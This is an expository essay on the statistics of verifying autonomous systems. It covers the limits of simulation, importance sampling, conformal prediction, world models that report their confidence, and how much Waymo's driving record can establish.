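A company can simulate a billion hours of driving much more cheaply than it can drive them. The results apply to real cars only as far as the simulator matches reality. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event in a run. A failure is one such event, so

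$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure})\ \le\ P_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure})+\delta.$$

After $n$ simulated runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the real failure probability is about $3/n+\delta$, and more runs shrink only the $3/n$ term.

Small errors add up over a rollout. Suppose that at each step the simulator's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\eta$. A real run and a simulated run can then be matched so that, as long as they have been identical so far, they separate at the next step with probability at most $\eta$. Over $T$ steps, the chance that they separate is at most

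$$1-(1-\eta)^T\ \le\ T\eta.$$

If $\eta$ is one in a million, then over 100 steps (ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second) $\delta$ can reach about one in 10,000. If this bound is all we know about the simulator, no number of simulated runs can certify a failure rate below about one in 10,000.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove a version of this bound that needs only a limit on how far the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one. It applies to any simulator, including a learned world model. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot by changing how much its starting position varied. The bound held with the stated confidence whenever the change in failure probability stayed within the limit. But the limits they tried went up to 15 percentage points, and they say choosing the right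 one for a real robot may be hard.

Measuring $\delta$ directly would make the simulator unnecessary. To rule out an omitted hazard that causes one real failure in a million runs, testers would need about three million real runs, and those runs would establish the failure rate without the simulator. Wang and colleagues add that a simulator used for testing should be independent of the system it tests.

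A proven error bound can overcome this limit if testers count a simulated run as a success only when it passes by more than the bound. Simulating many runs then becomes useful again, but the argument depends on the proof and the measurements behind it.

Without such a proof, real tests can correct the simulator's average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeated each real test in a physics engine and then ran many extra simulations. Their estimate of a robot's real performance is, roughly,

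$$\text{average simulated score}\;+\;\text{average of (real score}-\text{simulated score)}.$$

The second average uses only the paired tests, so adding more simulations doesn't reduce its uncertainty. For one robot policy, adding 700 simulations to 60 paired tests narrowed the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken over a quarter more real tests. For another policy, 5,000 simulations gave nearly all the benefit of 50,000. In a third case, the simulated scores had almost no correlation with the real ones, and simulation didn't reduce the number of real tests needed.

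*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to robots that do delicate work with their hands. The correction suits research on robots that fail often. If a robot failed only once in a million attempts, nearly every pair would show success in both reality and simulation, so 60 pairs would give almost no information about how the two differ.

### Making rare events common

Plain simulation also wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. Suppose one drive in 100,000 is on ice and the car crashes on a tenth of those drives, or one drive in a million. Estimating this rate to within about 10% would take around 100 million simulated drives.

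Importance sampling, the basic method of rare-event sampling, simulates dangerous conditions more often and then corrects for having done so. Let $f(x)$ be the real probability of conditions $x$ and $g(x)$ the probability with which the simulator chooses them. The estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If every simulated drive is on ice, each crash counts as one hundred-thousandth of a crash. About 900 drives then give the same precision as 100 million did before.

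This can remove the computing problem, but the result is still the simulator's failure rate, so the inequality above still applies. The result also depends on knowing $f$. If ice is ten times as common as the engineers think, crashes on ice are also ten times as common as they estimate. The 900 drives on ice provide no evidence about failures caused by low sun. Badithela and colleagues mention an earlier project that used importance sampling to assess self-driving software, and warn that errors in modelling real conditions can bias such guarantees.

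The same idea works without a simulator. A company could make 900 real stops on an icy test track and use weather and traffic records to estimate how often its cars will meet ice. Real stops avoid the simulator's errors about braking, but the company would still have to show that the track resembles icy public roads.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far count a machine's failures. Conformal prediction instead puts a range around each of a model's predictions, using the model's past errors. It needs no knowledge of how the model works. For a model that predicts stopping distances, it has four steps:

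1. The developer collects $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training. Each is a complete stop, with the predicted and actual distances.
2. For each case, the developer records by how much the actual distance exceeded the prediction, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest.
3. To allow a miss rate of $\alpha$, the developer takes the error in position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the quantile.
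4. The model adds that error to each new prediction, and the total is an upper limit on the stopping distance.

With 99 calibration stops and a 5% miss rate, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 2 metres, a prediction of 40 metres becomes "at most 42 metres".

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any position when the errors are sorted. It therefore falls within the first $k$ positions with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

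For a miss rate of one in a million, $k$ exceeds $n$ unless there are at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the only valid limit is infinity. With exactly that many, the limit is the largest error in the set. The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected, and with 999,999 cases there is a 37% chance that the actual set gives a miss rate above one in a million. To be 95% confident that the actual set gives a miss rate no higher than that, the developer needs about three million cases, the same number the $3/p$ rule gives.

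Exchangeability also fails easily. Consecutive moments of one drive resemble each other, so researchers often treat a whole trajectory as a single case, as Vincent and colleagues note. Stops recorded in summer are not exchangeable with stops in winter. Exchangeability also breaks when a planner favors actions with overoptimistic predictions.

Ghosh accepts calibrated uncertainty with a coverage guarantee as a form of verification, but ranks it below an error bound derived in advance from a model's structure. One reason to agree is that conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, so a method with 95% coverage could still fail on every icy drive.

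Ideally, the 95% would hold for each exact set of conditions. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can promise this and still give useful ranges for every possible distribution, if conditions such as speed and temperature vary continuously. The proof compares two worlds:

1. Take any method that keeps the promise in every possible world, using $n$ calibration cases. Choose a region of conditions so narrow that its probability $\beta$ makes $n\beta$ tiny. The calibration data then almost certainly contain no case from that region.
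2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only inside the region, where the stopping distance could fall anywhere in a range of width $M$ with equal probability.
3. To keep its promise in the second world, the method must give ranges that cover, on average, at least 95% of that width inside the region.
4. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, except with probability at most $n\beta$. In the real world, the average width in the region must therefore be at least $(0.95-n\beta)M$.

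Nothing limits $M$, so the average width must be infinite. Developers can avoid this result by assuming, for example, that stopping distance changes only gradually with temperature, or by settling for a guarantee for each broad group, such as all icy roads. But each group then needs its own calibration cases, and guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million on ice takes a million icy stops.

Several methods deal with a shift between calibration and use. One gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. If ice made up 1% of the calibration stops but will make up 20% of the stops in use, each icy calibration stop gets a weight of 20. This works only if the developer knows these proportions and the car behaves on ice as it did during calibration. If the developer knows only that the distribution of cases has shifted by at most $\delta$, the guaranteed coverage falls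 from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\delta$.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the miss rate used for the next prediction, $\alpha_{t+1}$, after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-m_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. Misses widen the ranges and successes slowly narrow them, which keeps the long-run miss rate close to the target. This works well for a target of 5%. For a target of one in a million, with $\gamma=0.01$, a single miss pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero, which makes the range unlimited, and recovery takes about a million predictions. A machine making ten predictions a second would have no usable range for about 28 hours. The method also adjusts only after a miss, which is too late if the miss causes a crash.

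### World models that report their confidence

A single range per prediction is of little use for a generated video, because part of a frame may be right and the rest wrong. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin et al., 2025) trains a robot video model to estimate its confidence in each small piece of every frame. A second, smaller network uses the video model's internal values to estimate the probability $q$ that a piece is accurate, meaning that its error in the compressed latent space is below a chosen threshold.

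One version trains this network to minimise $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the piece was accurate and 0 if not. If such pieces are accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2,$$

which is smallest at $q=0.7$. The network therefore does best by reporting the true probability. A confidence estimate is calibrated if pieces given 70% confidence turn out accurate 70% of the time.

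Mei and colleagues trained the system on recordings of a robot arm in 24 environments and found low calibration errors on test recordings. Its confidence maps also flagged some clear physical impossibilities. In one generated video, the robot reached for a pot and a green object appeared from nowhere in its gripper, and the map marked the object as unreliable.

Confidence estimates can be well calibrated without reliably separating good predictions from bad ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in everything, it is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of any particular mistake. The correlation between confidence and error, which would be −1 if confidence always fell as error rose, was −0.37 for the version with a fixed threshold and −0.17 for the version whose threshold users can change. So the estimates contain some information about error, but many errors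 must still come with fairly high confidence.

Mei and colleagues tested the system in conditions that differed from its training data. They recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot, ten for each of five changes: unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and gripper appearance. The generated videos got worse, and in the examples shown the confidence maps marked the parts that went wrong. The researchers report that the confidence estimates stayed calibrated, although their theoretical guarantee covers only the training distribution. They also warn that the system can lose track of uncertain areas in long videos.

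Even if all 50 trajectories had passed without a missed error, the $3/p$ rule would give only 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of such trajectories contain one. The researchers also mostly changed how the scene looked, and when they attached towels and soft toys to the gripper, they took care not to alter its motion noticeably. A wet floor may look dry but still change how objects on it move. Cao and Bansal tested a change of this kind, a slippery area, and disagreement among predictors failed to reveal it. Mei and colleagues' method works differently and might do better, but it still needs such a test.

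### What Waymo's record can support

Waymo's cars have one of the largest safety records of any machines that rely on learned software. By the end of June 2026, they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. In the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026).

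Waymo's crash record strongly supports the claim that its cars have had fewer injury crashes than people would have had on similar roads. Injury crashes are common enough to give a fairly precise rate. If the cars had been in 200 of them, for example, chance would make the rate uncertain by only about 14% either way. A poor choice of human drivers for comparison could introduce a larger error, but it would have to overstate the human crash rate more than fivefold to account for the whole difference.

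Deaths are much rarer. At the 2013 American rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal events in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none over that distance, the record would only just support the claim that they are no worse than that average. With one fatal event, they would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. The average also covers every kind of American road, so it is a poor comparison for a fleet that drives mostly in cities.

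The aviation target is even further away. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles is 13.5 million hours. If there had been no dangerous failures in that time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 4.5 million hours, more than 200 times the target of one in a billion hours.

An average over all these miles is also weak evidence of how the cars handle unusual situations. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so these failures would not have added any injury crashes to its statistics. They also show why a fleet's miles are not fully independent. The cars run similar software, so if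 one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same.

The record also can't show how accurate Waymo's world model is, because the miles test the whole car, including its sensors, planning software and fallback behaviour. Waymo announced its simulator based on Genie 3 only in 2026, so software developed without it probably drove many of the miles. The record does show that a company can build cars that crash less than human drivers do without first proving that the software will never make a mistake.

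Before returning to freeways, Waymo could test a narrower claim, such as that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one construction closure in 1,000. Showing this would take about 3,000 closures without a failure, which is feasible because crews can build closures on a test track. The crews would have to vary the cones, signs and police cars as much as real closures do, because driving through one closure 3,000 times would test little more than driving through it once. Salako and Muhammad describe how a company could then return gradually, starting with few cars and adding more as failure-free driving supports predictions further ahead.
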